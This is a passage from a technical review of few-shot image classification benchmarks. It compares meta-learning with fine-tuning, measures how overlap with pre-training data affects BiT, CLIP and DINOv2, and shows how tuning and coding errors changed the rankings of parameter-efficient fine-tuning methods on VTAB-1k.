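BiT's largest network had far more capacity than any of the meta-learners, so its lead alone is weak evidence for fine-tuning as a method. A fairer comparison is between models that all use a ResNet-18 and 126-pixel images. Among these, the older fine-tuning baseline beat Proto-MAML by 6.2 points on MD-v2 and 9.8 on VTAB-v2, and BiT beat Proto-MAML by more on both.

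BiT's lead over CrossTransformers was much larger on VTAB-v2 than on MD-v2. On MD-v2, BiT with a ResNet-18 and 224-pixel images matched CrossTransformers, and BiT with a ResNet-50 was slightly ahead. CrossTransformers uses a ResNet-34, which falls between the two in size, so BiT's overall lead on MD-v2 can be attributed to its larger network. On VTAB-v2, even the smallest BiT network, with smaller images, was 12 points ahead. Using the largest BiT network instead added only five points, so network size can't explain the gap.

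Some of that gap arises because the researchers chose BiT's step size and training length using labelled validation images from the VTAB tasks, while the meta-learners used settings chosen on Meta-Dataset episodes. The fine-tuning baseline did not have this advantage and still beat CrossTransformers by 5.7 points on VTAB-v2.

Dumoulin and colleagues suspected that Proto-MAML adapted too little, since it took ten steps per task and the baseline took 100. When they gave Proto-MAML settings close to the baseline's, including 100 steps, its results improved on both halves of the benchmark. The number of steps is one of many details that can affect results. MAML's original results also changed greatly with its step size, and the two fine-tuning methods differed by nearly seven points on VTAB-v2 with the same network and image size.

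### Were meta-learners short of memory?

Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) defended meta-learning in *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images*. Fine-tuning can process a dataset in small batches and discard each one before loading the next. A meta-learner must process the whole support set before measuring the error on the query images, and it must keep the intermediate results in memory to trace that error back. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of images and to the square of their width. This had limited most meta-learners to small images and small networks. CrossTransformers was an exception, but it took seven days to train on eight graphics processors.

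Their remedy, LITE, uses the fact that many meta-learners combine the support images by adding up one contribution from each. If $e_n$ is the contribution of image $n$, and $L$ is the error on the query images, then the gradient with respect to the meta-learner's weights $\phi$ is

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} = L'\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{de_n}{d\phi} \;\approx\; L'\,\frac{N}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{de_{n_h}}{d\phi},$$

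where $L'$ is the sensitivity of the error to the total, and $n_1,\dots,n_H$ are images picked at random. LITE computes the total from all $N$ images but traces the error back through only $H$ of them, which is where most of the memory goes. With 1,000 support images and $H = 40$, each chosen image counts 25 times. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

Bronskill and colleagues applied LITE to Simple CNAPs, which builds on the method by Requeima and colleagues. Simple CNAPs keeps a pre-trained network frozen and trains a second network to predict from the support set how to rescale the frozen network's features. It needs no training steps at test time. With a small network and 224-pixel images, it scored 73.9% on MD-v2 and 51.4% on VTAB-v2, up from 68.4% and 44.7% with 84-pixel images.

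These were the best results for any meta-learner at the time, and they show that small images had held the approach back. They are weaker evidence that meta-learning had caught up with fine-tuning. The comparison used the ResNet-18 version of BiT, which scored 71.5% and 64.3%, and the largest BiT network had already scored higher on both halves of the benchmark. Simple CNAPs had also trained on Omniglot, aircraft and the other Meta-Dataset sources, while this BiT network had trained only on ImageNet. On the two MD-v2 datasets that neither had trained on, traffic signs and common objects, BiT scored about ten points higher.

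LITE itself contributed less than the larger images did. In a control without LITE, Bronskill and colleagues used 224-pixel images but limited training episodes to 40 support images. This scored 74.3% on MD-v2, slightly above the LITE version, and 49.0% on VTAB-v2. LITE also did not improve results on the structured tasks, where Simple CNAPs averaged 30.8% with LITE and 31.7% with small images and no LITE, compared with 53.0% for BiT's ResNet-18.

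Meta-learning has a stronger case where speed matters. Bronskill and colleagues also tested on ORBIT, a collection of videos that blind and low-vision people recorded of their own belongings to teach a program to recognise them. Simple CNAPs adapted to a new user in about three seconds, while training a linear classifier on the same type of frozen network took 140 seconds. Simple CNAPs was also more accurate, identifying the object in 91.8% of uncluttered videos, compared with 85.9% for the linear classifier. But it had been trained on videos from 44 other users, while the linear classifier's network had been trained only on ImageNet. Someone who expects many similar tasks and can collect examples of them in advance may well prefer the meta-learner.

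### The question in 2025 and 2026

The results above are now of historical interest, since few researchers still choose between training a small network on episodes and training it as a classifier. They usually download a large pre-trained network and adapt it. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes freezing the network and training a linear output layer as common practice.

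Recent studies therefore mostly compare ways of adapting such a network. Luo and colleagues found that many elaborate transfer methods had a negligible practical advantage over fine-tuning all the weights. In *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, Zhao and Li (2026) skip the intermediate training stage and adapt CLIP directly on the support images of four unfamiliar datasets. In 5-way 5-shot episodes, LoRA averaged 66.0% accuracy, and their addition to LoRA raised the average to 68.0%. Accuracy varied far more between datasets than between methods. LoRA scored 96.2% on crop diseases but 24.4% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 20%.

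These newer methods still use some ideas from meta-learning. Xu and colleagues build prototypes by matching parts of images, as CrossTransformers does. But CrossTransformers trains every weight on episodes beforehand, whereas Xu and colleagues freeze the pre-trained network and train only on the support set of the test episode. Their method keeps the labelling rule without the meta-training, much like the control in the first Meta-Dataset study.

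Episodic training is used for models that learn "in context", meaning they receive the labelled examples as part of their input and don't change their weights. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trains such a model on 5-way 5-shot episodes for 300,000 steps. One version needs no labels in training, because it treats each randomly drawn image as its own class and makes the other examples of that class by altering copies of the image.

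Researchers also use meta-learning to decide how to fine-tune. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data* compares DINOv2 with Quick-Tune, which uses results from earlier tasks to choose a pre-trained network and its fine-tuning settings. The argument for such a system is that one large, general network may be a poor choice when a task differs greatly from its pre-training data, and that adapting it takes a lot of compute.

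## Had the model already learned something close to the test task?

A pre-training set of hundreds of millions of pictures almost certainly includes mushrooms, and it may include some of the test photographs. The rules of VTAB and Meta-Dataset exclude only part of this overlap. Researchers have measured how much the rest matters by removing material from the pre-training data and, more recently, by making a trained model forget it.

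### Images, classes and subjects

Suppose one of the mycologist's five species is the fly agaric. Image overlap means the pre-training data contained one of the test photographs, or a near copy of it. Class overlap means the data contained other photographs labelled as fly agarics. Domain coverage means the data contained many photographs of mushrooms, whether or not any were fly agarics.

| Benchmark | Same images | Same classes | Same subject area |
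|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Meta-Dataset | Forbidden | Forbidden within a dataset, allowed between datasets | Allowed |
| VTAB+MD | Forbidden | Forbidden within a Meta-Dataset source, allowed in outside data | Allowed |

Enforcing a ban on shared images requires searching for duplicates, because the same photograph can end up in two collections without anyone having copied it from one to the other. Triantafillou and colleagues found that ImageNet shared 43 photographs with Birds, 92 with Caltech-101 (a VTAB task), and 286 with Caltech-256.

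Shared classes are much more common. ImageNet and VTAB's Pets both include the beagle, the pug, the Samoyed and the Siamese cat, among other breeds. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 share classes such as lion, porcupine and mushroom.

### Taking birds and aircraft out of JFT

*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* reports a direct experiment on overlap. The researchers pre-trained the same BiT network, a ResNet-50, on three versions of Google's JFT collection. The first was unmodified. The second excluded every image that also appears in an MD-v2 test dataset, about 6,000 images or 0.002% of the total. The third excluded all images in classes related to aircraft, birds or fungi, about nine million images or 3% of the total. The table also includes the same network pre-trained on ImageNet, from another experiment in the paper.

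| Test dataset | All of JFT | JFT without test images | JFT without aircraft, birds and fungi | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 87.1% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Birds | 92.5% | 92.6% | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Fungi | 56.0% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Textures | 87.4% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Common objects | 70.4% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| Traffic signs | 66.2% | 66.1% | 63.8% | 73.5% |
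| Omniglot | 69.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% | 68.0% |
| Quick Draw | 64.0% | 63.7% | 64.5% | 66.6% |
| **Average** | **74.1%** | **74.2%** | **70.3%** | **73.3%** |

Removing the copies changed every score by less than one point. Removing the classes lowered the scores by 14.0 points on aircraft and 13.3 on birds, where the error rate nearly tripled, from 7.5% to 20.8%. The other six scores changed by at most 2.4 points, within their margins of error.

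The comparison with ImageNet shows how much the subject of the pre-training images matters. ImageNet is far smaller than JFT, but dozens of its classes are birds. The network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 11.6 points higher on Birds than the one pre-trained on about 290 million JFT images with the bird classes removed.

The Fungi score hardly fell, perhaps because JFT was little help on that dataset anyway. Even with all its classes, pretraining on JFT gave a lower Fungi score than pretraining on ImageNet. The margin of error was also more than four points either way, so the experiment could have missed a real loss of several points.

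The paper concludes that domain coverage matters and individual duplicates do not. The evidence about duplicates is good, but the claim about domain coverage goes a little too far, because the experiment can't separate domain coverage from class overlap. Deleting every bird class from JFT removes any test species it contained along with all their relatives. Separating the two effects would require a version of JFT that lost only the test species and kept the other birds.

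The researchers also did not try removing a random 3% of JFT, although the steady scores on textures and common objects make it unlikely that the smaller amount of data caused the drop. They selected images by class, so a picture labelled as a harbour could have stayed in even if it showed a gull. They reported results from this experiment only for MD-v2, not for VTAB tasks such as Pets.

### Memorised answers or broad knowledge?

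These results could mean that large networks do well because they remember the answers. But pre-training is also supposed to supply broad knowledge, which could include knowledge of birds. The JFT experiment rules out the crudest form of memorisation, since copies of test images made no difference. The network trained without any bird classes still scored 79.2% on episodes with five to 30 species, where guessing would score between 3% and 20%.

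The two readings predict different results on tasks unlike anything in a photo collection. If a network mostly recalls similar pictures and classes, training on more photographs should not improve its scores on Omniglot's characters or on structured tasks such as judging an angle. It might help on Quick Draw, whose classes are mostly ordinary things, but only if what the network learned from photographs of cats, for example, carries over to line drawings. If more photographs make a network better at seeing in general, scores should rise on all three.

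The next table gives results for the largest BiT network in the study, pre-trained on three collections of increasing size. The full ImageNet is the collection that the standard 1,000 classes come from.

| Test | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | Full ImageNet (13 million) | JFT (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 72.4% | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| Quick Draw | 65.1% | 69.2% | 71.3% |
| VTAB structured tasks | 57.9% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
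| Traffic signs | 76.2% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| House numbers | 79.2% | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Aircraft | 78.3% | 75.5% | 93.3% |
| Fungi | 60.7% | 70.7% | 62.6% |
| VTAB's Flowers102 | 81.9% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4% | 78.1% | 76.3% |

Neither reading fits the results perfectly. JFT raised the scores on Omniglot and Quick Draw by four to six points, which suggests some general benefit, but the margins of error are about four points either way. With the smaller ResNet-50, moving from ImageNet to JFT raised Omniglot by 1.4 points and lowered Quick Draw by 2.6. The average on structured tasks fell slightly, and scores on traffic signs and house numbers fell too.

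The large gains depended on what was in the collection. JFT raised the aircraft score by 15 points, while the full ImageNet lowered it slightly. On fungi, the full ImageNet added ten points and JFT only two, although JFT has over 20 times as many images. If the amount of data were the main cause, JFT should have produced the larger gain on both.

However, the structured tasks do little to distinguish between the two readings, because training on object labels tends to discard information about position, whatever else the network learns.

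Whether earlier familiarity makes a score misleading depends on what someone wants to know. If the mycologist wants to identify well-photographed species, a network trained on many mushroom images is the right choice, and its benchmark score should reflect that. The same score would be a poor guide to how well the network would perform on something new to the web. Kravets and colleagues give the examples of an emerging disease and a new type of harmful AI-generated content.

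Familiarity also makes pre-training methods harder to compare. A network that trained on more images of aircraft may beat another on the Aircraft dataset even if it did not learn more efficiently from its data.

### How often CLIP has seen a concept

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data for the original CLIP, but researchers have trained their own versions on open collections of captioned pictures and counted what those collections contain. The largest collection in the studies below is LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

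Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for 4,029 concepts taken from 27 test datasets. They counted a picture only if the words appeared in its caption and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the picture. They then tested CLIP "zero-shot", which means that the model picks the class name that best matches a picture and gets no labelled examples. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, roughly

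$$\mathrm{accuracy}(c) \approx a + b \log_{10} n_c,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of pre-training pictures that show concept $c$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and dataset. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 therefore brings the same gain as going from 100,000 to a million. Most concepts are at the poor end of this scale, since more than two thirds of them hardly occur in the collections at all.

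The trend could have arisen only because common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues started from 200 million LAION pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and tested CLIP models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation between accuracy and concept frequency remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with artificial captions.

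They also built a test set called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for the more capable models.

These results are correlations, and rare concepts may be harder for reasons besides their rarity. For example, a tropical kingbird looks much like other kingbirds, while few things look like a school bus. A zero-shot test also requires the model to have learned the name of each class. VTAB and Meta-Dataset provide labelled pictures, so a model can do well on a mushroom whose name was not in its training data, as long as its features separate that mushroom from the others. The slope $b$ may therefore be smaller on few-shot tasks.

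### How close CLIP's training pictures are to the test

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined individual pictures instead of concepts. One of its test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the ImageNet classes. LAION contains many drawings, so CLIP's good results on this test set are weaker evidence that it generalises beyond photographs than people often assume. LAION has near copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

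For each test picture $t_i$ they found the most similar picture in a training collection $D$,

$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x),$$

where $s$ compares the features that a CLIP model computes from the two pictures and can reach 1. Accuracy rose steadily with this number. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% when it was practically identical.

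They then retrained CLIP after deleting every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than any ImageNet picture is. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a mushroom had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. This left CLIP with no closer match to any test picture than a model trained on ImageNet has. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, though it fell more on some test sets. So although CLIP is more likely to get a picture right when its training data contains a near copy, the near copies are mostly not the reason.

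Accuracy did fall when Mayilvahanan and colleagues made larger cuts to the training data. They removed between a quarter and three quarters of a 200-million-picture version of LAION. When they started with the pictures most similar to the test set, accuracy dropped much faster than when they removed the same number at random. Starting with the least similar pictures did little harm, even when they removed half of the collection.

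This is close to the pattern in the JFT experiment, in that removing the few closest pictures hurts performance only slightly but removing a large part of the relevant material hurts it a lot. However, neither study rules out that class overlap helped the model. The pruned collections could still contain ordinary photographs of every class in ImageNet-Sketch, so the retrained CLIP may have needed only to recognise familiar things in a less familiar style.

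### How benchmark datasets guided DINOv2's training data

DINOv2 trains without labels, so class overlap in the strict sense can't arise, but its makers deliberately increased its domain coverage of many benchmarks. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe how they assembled its 142 million training pictures:

1. They collected more than a billion pictures from the web and removed near copies, which left 1.1 billion.
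2. They removed pictures that were too similar to images in their evaluation datasets, which left 744 million.
3. They used a set of existing datasets as examples of what to look for, and retrieved web pictures that resembled them.

For small datasets, the last step grouped the web pictures into 100,000 clusters. The program found the clusters that matched more than three of a dataset's pictures and took up to 10,000 web pictures from each, with a limit of one million per dataset. The 1,020 training photographs of Flowers102 brought in a million web pictures, nearly a thousand for each original.

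The example datasets included the training images of five of VTAB's seven natural tasks (Caltech101, DTD, Flowers102, Pets and Sun397). One table in the paper also marks CIFAR-100 as an example dataset, but the detailed list of sources omits it. The selection also used images from KITTI, the driving dataset behind one of VTAB's structured tasks, but none from the four specialized tasks. From Meta-Dataset, the list includes Aircraft, Birds, Textures, VGG Flower and ImageNet.

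Oquab and colleagues say they aimed to cover as many domains as possible. They left some datasets out so that they could test the model on domains the selection didn't cover. To avoid image overlap, they searched for near copies, but only among the web pictures. They added the 14.2 million pictures of the full ImageNet without this check, so any copies of test images among them may have remained.

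DINOv2 did not train on the Pets photographs, but they were used to help choose its training images. It is debatable whether this respects VTAB's rule against using the evaluation datasets in pre-training. A good score on Pets is still useful to someone who wants to classify pets, but it is weaker evidence of how DINOv2 would perform on subjects that did not guide the choice of images. DINOv2's advantage over a network whose training images were not chosen this way may also come partly from that choice.

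The guidance can't explain all of DINOv2's results. Fungi was not among the example datasets, but DINOv2 does very well on it.

### Do rare names explain CLIP's trouble with mushrooms?

Luo and colleagues included Fungi in FewTrans, their benchmark of small tasks with 2 to 15 classes. After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 54.8% on Fungi and the base-sized DINOv2 scored 74.9%. CLIP also trailed DINOv2 on Plant Disease but clearly beat it on aircraft.

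Luo and colleagues attribute this to the class names. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and it normally classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The names in Fungi are mostly scientific Latin, such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, which rarely appear in captions. The names in Plant Disease are unusual combinations of common words, such as "cedar apple rust leaf". CLIP gained more from fine-tuning on datasets whose class names contained rarer words (the rank correlation between word frequency and gain was −0.88).

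We can check this explanation against another test in the same paper, in which Luo and colleagues used CLIP's image network alone, with an ordinary output layer that does not use names.

| Model | Fungi | Plant Disease | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names, no examples | 38.7% | 46.0% | 69.2% |
| CLIP with class names, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| CLIP's image network alone, fine-tuned | 58.9% | 83.7% | 70.7% |
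| MAE, pre-trained on ImageNet | 62.1% | 85.9% | 52.3% |
| BiT, pre-trained on the full ImageNet | 67.9% | 91.1% | 57.5% |
| DINOv2, base version | 74.9% | 91.8% | 70.3% |

Dropping the names raised CLIP's score on Fungi by 4.1 points, so the names were a handicap, but this closed only about a fifth of the 20-point gap to DINOv2. The best adaptation method brought CLIP's image network to 64.5%, still ten points behind DINOv2. Even MAE, which was pretrained only on ImageNet, did better than CLIP's fine-tuned image network. CLIP's visual features themselves seem to be less suited to fungi.

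Domain coverage is a plausible reason. BiT did better on Fungi after training on the full ImageNet than after training on the much larger JFT, and DINOv2 was trained on the full ImageNet and about 57 million web pictures that resemble those in it. The number of mushroom pictures in CLIP's training data is unknown.

The explanation by names fits Aircraft less well. Luo and colleagues also count labels such as "A340-600" as difficult names, because they mean little in ordinary language. But CLIP scored 69.2% on Aircraft from the names alone, almost as much as its image network scored after fine-tuning on labelled examples. People who post photographs of aircraft often give the exact model, so CLIP may have learned these labels the same way it learned other names.

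The correlation is also less reliable than it seems. Its reported p-value of 0.0039 is what one would expect from eight datasets, but the benchmark has ten. Fine-tuning added 16.1 points on Fungi but 19.1 on Quick Draw, whose class names are mostly everyday words. CLIP also has more room to improve on datasets where it starts badly, whether the names or the pictures are the cause.

### Making CLIP forget the test classes

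Outsiders can't retrain the original CLIP with the test classes left out, so Kravets and colleagues changed the finished model instead. They did this for seven datasets, one at a time, including Caltech101, Flowers102 and the datasets behind Meta-Dataset's Aircraft and Birds.

Their method looks for weights that matter for the classes to be forgotten but not for other things. For each weight $\theta_i$ it estimates two sensitivities, $F_i^{\text{forget}}$ and $F_i^{\text{retain}}$, which measure how strongly the weight affects CLIP's error on pictures to forget and on pictures to remember. If $F_i^{\text{forget}}$ is more than $\alpha$ times $F_i^{\text{retain}}$, the method shrinks the weight:

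$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i^{\text{retain}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\, 1\right).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how many weights shrink and by how much. After the weights were shrunk, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten classes averaged about 3.5%, while its accuracy on five unrelated datasets had fallen by less than three points.

Kravets and colleagues then gave the altered CLIP between one and 16 labelled images per class. Across thirteen existing methods of adapting CLIP, accuracy was on average 55 points lower than with the unaltered model. With their own method, SEPRES, it fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%. Like the earlier method SEP, SEPRES learns extra inputs for CLIP's layers, but it also adds a trainable vector to the text features of each class name.

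At first sight this suggests that nearly all of CLIP's few-shot performance comes from classes it already knew. The scores with 16 images per class point to a narrower explanation:

| Forgotten dataset | LoRA | PromptSRC | SEP | SEPRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 18.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 94.8% |
| Flowers102 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 17.1% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 80.8% |
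| Birds | 23.1% | 23.6% | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Aircraft | 46.1% | 41.7% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

LoRA, PromptSRC and SEP work in different ways, but on most datasets they stop at almost the same score. One likely reason is that the forgetting damaged the text features so badly that many class names became indistinguishable, which would limit any method that classifies by name. SEPRES can separate the names again with its extra vectors, and its 94.8% on Caltech101 shows that the image features could still support a good classifier. The other methods' collapse may therefore be due more to the indistinguishable names than to lost visual knowledge. A linear probe on the altered image network would have helped to settle this, but Kravets and colleagues did not include one.

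Kravets and colleagues checked whether forgetting a class is like never having learned it. They trained small versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all dogs, all birds or all vehicles, and compared each with a version trained on everything and then made to forget the same group. Most adaptation methods scored about equally badly on both, which they take as support for their procedure.

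The agreement is poor for SEPRES, the one method that learned the missing classes reasonably well. With 16 images per class, it reached 56.4% on birds when CLIP had forgotten them, but only 28.6% when CLIP had never seen them. The corresponding scores were 27.4% and 13.5% for dogs, and 41.6% and 30.1% for vehicles. Some knowledge of the forgotten classes evidently remained in the weights, and a few examples could bring it back. SEPRES's 56.4% average on the original CLIP therefore probably overstates how well it would learn classes the model has never seen.

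In a further experiment, Kravets and colleagues made CLIP forget more, until it had lost 25% and then 50% of its general knowledge, as measured on the unrelated datasets. SEPRES's average on the target classes fell from 56.4% to 48.9% and then to 42.6%. CLIP could hardly recognise those classes even after the mildest forgetting, so knowing about other things apparently also helps a model learn a new class, though shrinking so many weights may also have made the network harder to train.

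## How much do tuning and implementation decide the ranking?

A benchmark score depends on the method, the researcher's settings and the code that runs the test. On VTAB and Meta-Dataset, a different learning rate or a single coding error has often changed a score by more than the difference between competing methods.

### Tuning in the original studies

The small search in the VTAB study by Zhai and colleagues varied only the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the length of training. The larger search also varied the image size, cropping, number of images per step, penalty on large weights and rule for updating the weights. The larger search raised the average score of the network trained from scratch from 42.1% to 59.2%, but raised the average of the network pre-trained on all labels only from 65.6% to 71.2%.

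The from-scratch network probably gained more from tuning because its results depend more on the settings. Zhai and colleagues plotted the full range of results for two tasks, CIFAR-100 and DMLab, and the pre-trained network's scores varied much less on both. A small search can also fail to show which model is better. On the task of judging the camera's height above a toy, the two networks scored about the same with the small search, at 36.9% from scratch and 35.8% with pre-training, but the from-scratch network scored 21 points higher with the larger search. When the networks were trained on each task's full training set, more tuning cut the average advantage of pre-training from 14.3 points to 4.7.

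The order of the best pre-training methods also changed. Adding rotation prediction to label training raised the score by 1.9 points after the small search but only 0.3 after the large one. The exemplar method's advantage stayed at about 1.5 points, so it ranked first after the large search.

A larger search doesn't improve every score. The pre-trained network's score fell from 89.8% to 83.6% on Caltech101 and from 54.6% to 48.9% on CIFAR-100. If the larger search compared its 100 combinations on only 200 validation images, it had about two images per class on these tasks, and the best combination on those images could easily have come first by chance.

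On Meta-Dataset, the learning rate for the steps MAML takes on each episode decided whether it came last. Triantafillou and colleagues first used 0.01, then raised it to about 0.1 after John Bronskill suggested a larger value shortly before publication. With training on ImageNet alone, the change raised MAML's score on aircraft from 34.5% to 56.2% and its mean over the ten datasets from 39.3% to 53.3%. The new mean ranked fourth among the seven methods, whereas the old one would have ranked last.

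The likely explanation is that the output layer's weights start at zero in this version of MAML. A few small gradient steps leave them close to zero, so little of the error signal reaches the features. Triantafillou and colleagues report tuning this learning rate, so the better value was presumably outside the range they first searched.

### What the parameter-efficient methods train

VTAB-1k has since become a common benchmark for PEFT methods. Most comparisons adapt the same network, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the labels of the full ImageNet. It represents each image patch by 768 numbers and passes the patches through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information across patches, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each patch separately.

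| Method | What it trains | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Visual prompt tuning (VPT) | Extra inputs, called prompts, that join the patches at every layer | 0.60 million |
| LoRA | A change to the attention weights, built from two small matrices | 0.29 million |
| SSF | A multiplier and an offset for each feature after every operation | 0.24 million |
| Adapter | A small two-step network added to each layer | 0.20 million |
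| FacT | A change to the weights of all layers at once, built from a few shared factors | 0.05 to 0.10 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 85.8 million |

The savings come from forcing the change through a narrow channel. An attention matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries. LoRA writes its change as

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}},$$

where $W_{\text{down}}$ has $r$ rows and $W_{\text{up}}$ has $r$ columns. With a rank $r$ of 8, the two matrices have only 12,288 entries between them.

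An adapter applies the same idea to the features. It changes a patch's features $x$ to

$$x + s\,\big(\sigma(xW_{\text{down}} + b_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}} + b_{\text{up}}\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the 768 numbers to $r$, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that keeps the two steps from being equivalent to a single linear one, $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to 768 numbers, and $s$ scales it. The $x$ at the front is a skip connection that passes the original features through unchanged, so the adapter only has to learn a correction.

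### Two faulty adapters

Papers on newer PEFT methods used adapters as a baseline that was easy to beat. In *Adapters Strike Back*, Steitz and Roth found average VTAB-1k scores of 60.8% and 73.9% for adapters in earlier papers. Their version, Adapter+, reached 77.6% using the same settings for all 19 tasks.

They then read the earlier code, and in the supplement to *Adapters Strike Back* they trace nearly all the published adapter scores to two implementations. The one released with VPT placed the adapter at a less effective point in the layer and set all its weights to zero at the start of training. Steitz and Roth write that this hinders training, but the formula above suggests that the adapter can never learn more than to add the same constant to every patch. If $W_{\text{down}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ and both offsets start at exactly zero, the squeezed features are also zero, and only $b_{\text{up}}$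 receives any error signal. The supplement gives this adapter's score as 60.0%, no better than the 61.0% of a linear probe.

The other implementation came with NOAH, a method that searches for a mix of adapters, LoRA and prompts for each task. This implementation left out the skip connection around the adapter, so the frozen feed-forward block's output could reach the rest of the network only through the adapter's eight numbers per patch. The adapter had to reproduce that output before it could improve on it. This version scored 73.9%.

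Later papers copied these results. The SSF paper reused the VPT figure, and the NOAH figure reappeared in the papers on FacT and SPT, a method that measures which weights matter most for a task and then adapts those. The adapter losses reported in several papers therefore came from the same two implementations.

Design choices mattered little by comparison. Steitz and Roth tried the adapter in four positions, and their averages on the validation images ranged from 75.1% to 76.0%. Letting the adapter learn a separate scale for each feature added half a percentage point.

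### Wrong colours and test-set selection

Before a network sees a picture, a program shifts and rescales its pixel values:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In this formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are constants for each colour channel. The standard ViT-B/16 was trained with both constants set to 0.5, which maps black to −1 and white to 1. Several PEFT implementations instead used the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values, which are 0.485 and 0.229 for the red channel. These values map black to about −2.1 and white to about 2.2 in that channel, so the network receives images with more than twice the contrast of those it was trained on.

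Steitz and Roth found that, on the validation images, the wrong constants lowered VPT's score by 3.4 points, LoRA's by 2.8, FacT's by 2.7 and Adapter+'s by 2.6. They suspect that VPT lost the most because prompts act only through attention, while the other methods can rescale the features directly. The error also moved VPT from above FacT to below it.

A more serious problem was that the released code for SSF, FacT and SPT checked accuracy on the test images during training and kept the best result. No real user could do this, and it favours lucky fluctuations. For example, on five datasets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars, Adapter+ averaged 90.7% at the end of training, but 91.4% when Steitz and Roth took the highest test accuracy reached during training on each dataset.

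They therefore re-ran the rival methods for the full 100 passes through the training images, with the right constants. SSF, which had used the right constants from the start, fell from 75.7% to 74.6%, and the larger version of SPT fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. VPT, also helped by a different optimiser, rose from 72.0% to 76.4%, which took it from last place among the published scores to nearly the top.

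Steitz and Roth were promoting their own method and had chosen its design using validation images from the same 19 tasks. Their criticism of the earlier code doesn't depend on this, and anyone can check it. Their method's lead of about one point over the best rival in the re-runs is less certain.

### Two careful comparisons with different rankings

Mai and colleagues had no new method to promote in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They adapted the same kind of ViT-B/16 with 14 PEFT methods, tuning the learning rate, the weight penalty and the size of the added parts for each. The next table compares their results with the others, and every score is the average of the three VTAB group averages.

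| Method | Published earlier | Re-run by Steitz and Roth | Tuned by Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | – | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| VPT, prompts at every layer | 72.0% | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| LoRA | – | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| SSF | 75.7% | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| FacT, larger version | 75.6% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Adapter after the feed-forward block | 60.0% and 73.9% | 77.6% | 76.9% |

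Both teams ranked adapters first and FacT second among these five PEFT methods, but VPT beat LoRA and SSF in one study and lost to both in the other. Thirteen of the 14 methods that Mai and colleagues tuned scored between 74.7% and 77.6%, and the other, which adds prompts only at the first layer, scored 67.3%. A gap of about a point among those 13 is hard to interpret because the two teams' scores for each of VPT, LoRA and SSF differ by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

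Even BitFit, which trains only the network's bias terms, reached 75.6%, although earlier work had dismissed it as inferior. The methods are closest on natural tasks, where the scores of all 13 span 1.7 points. They span six points on structured tasks, where methods that train more weights usually do better.

The two studies' results differ most on full fine-tuning, the main baseline for PEFT methods. LoRA leads it by 1.4 points in one study and 6.5 in the other. Steitz and Roth used a learning rate of 0.0001 for full fine-tuning, a tenth of their rate for adapters, because it worked better. The other study's search appears to have started at 0.001, so it may not have included a rate low enough for full fine-tuning.

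Randomly skipping layers of the frozen network during training helped the PEFT methods in both studies. It discourages the added weights from overfitting the 1,000 training images. Many PEFT programs leave it off. When Steitz and Roth used it for the network and the adapters together, their basic adapter's accuracy on the validation images rose from 73.7% to 76.0%, a larger gain than from any of their design changes.

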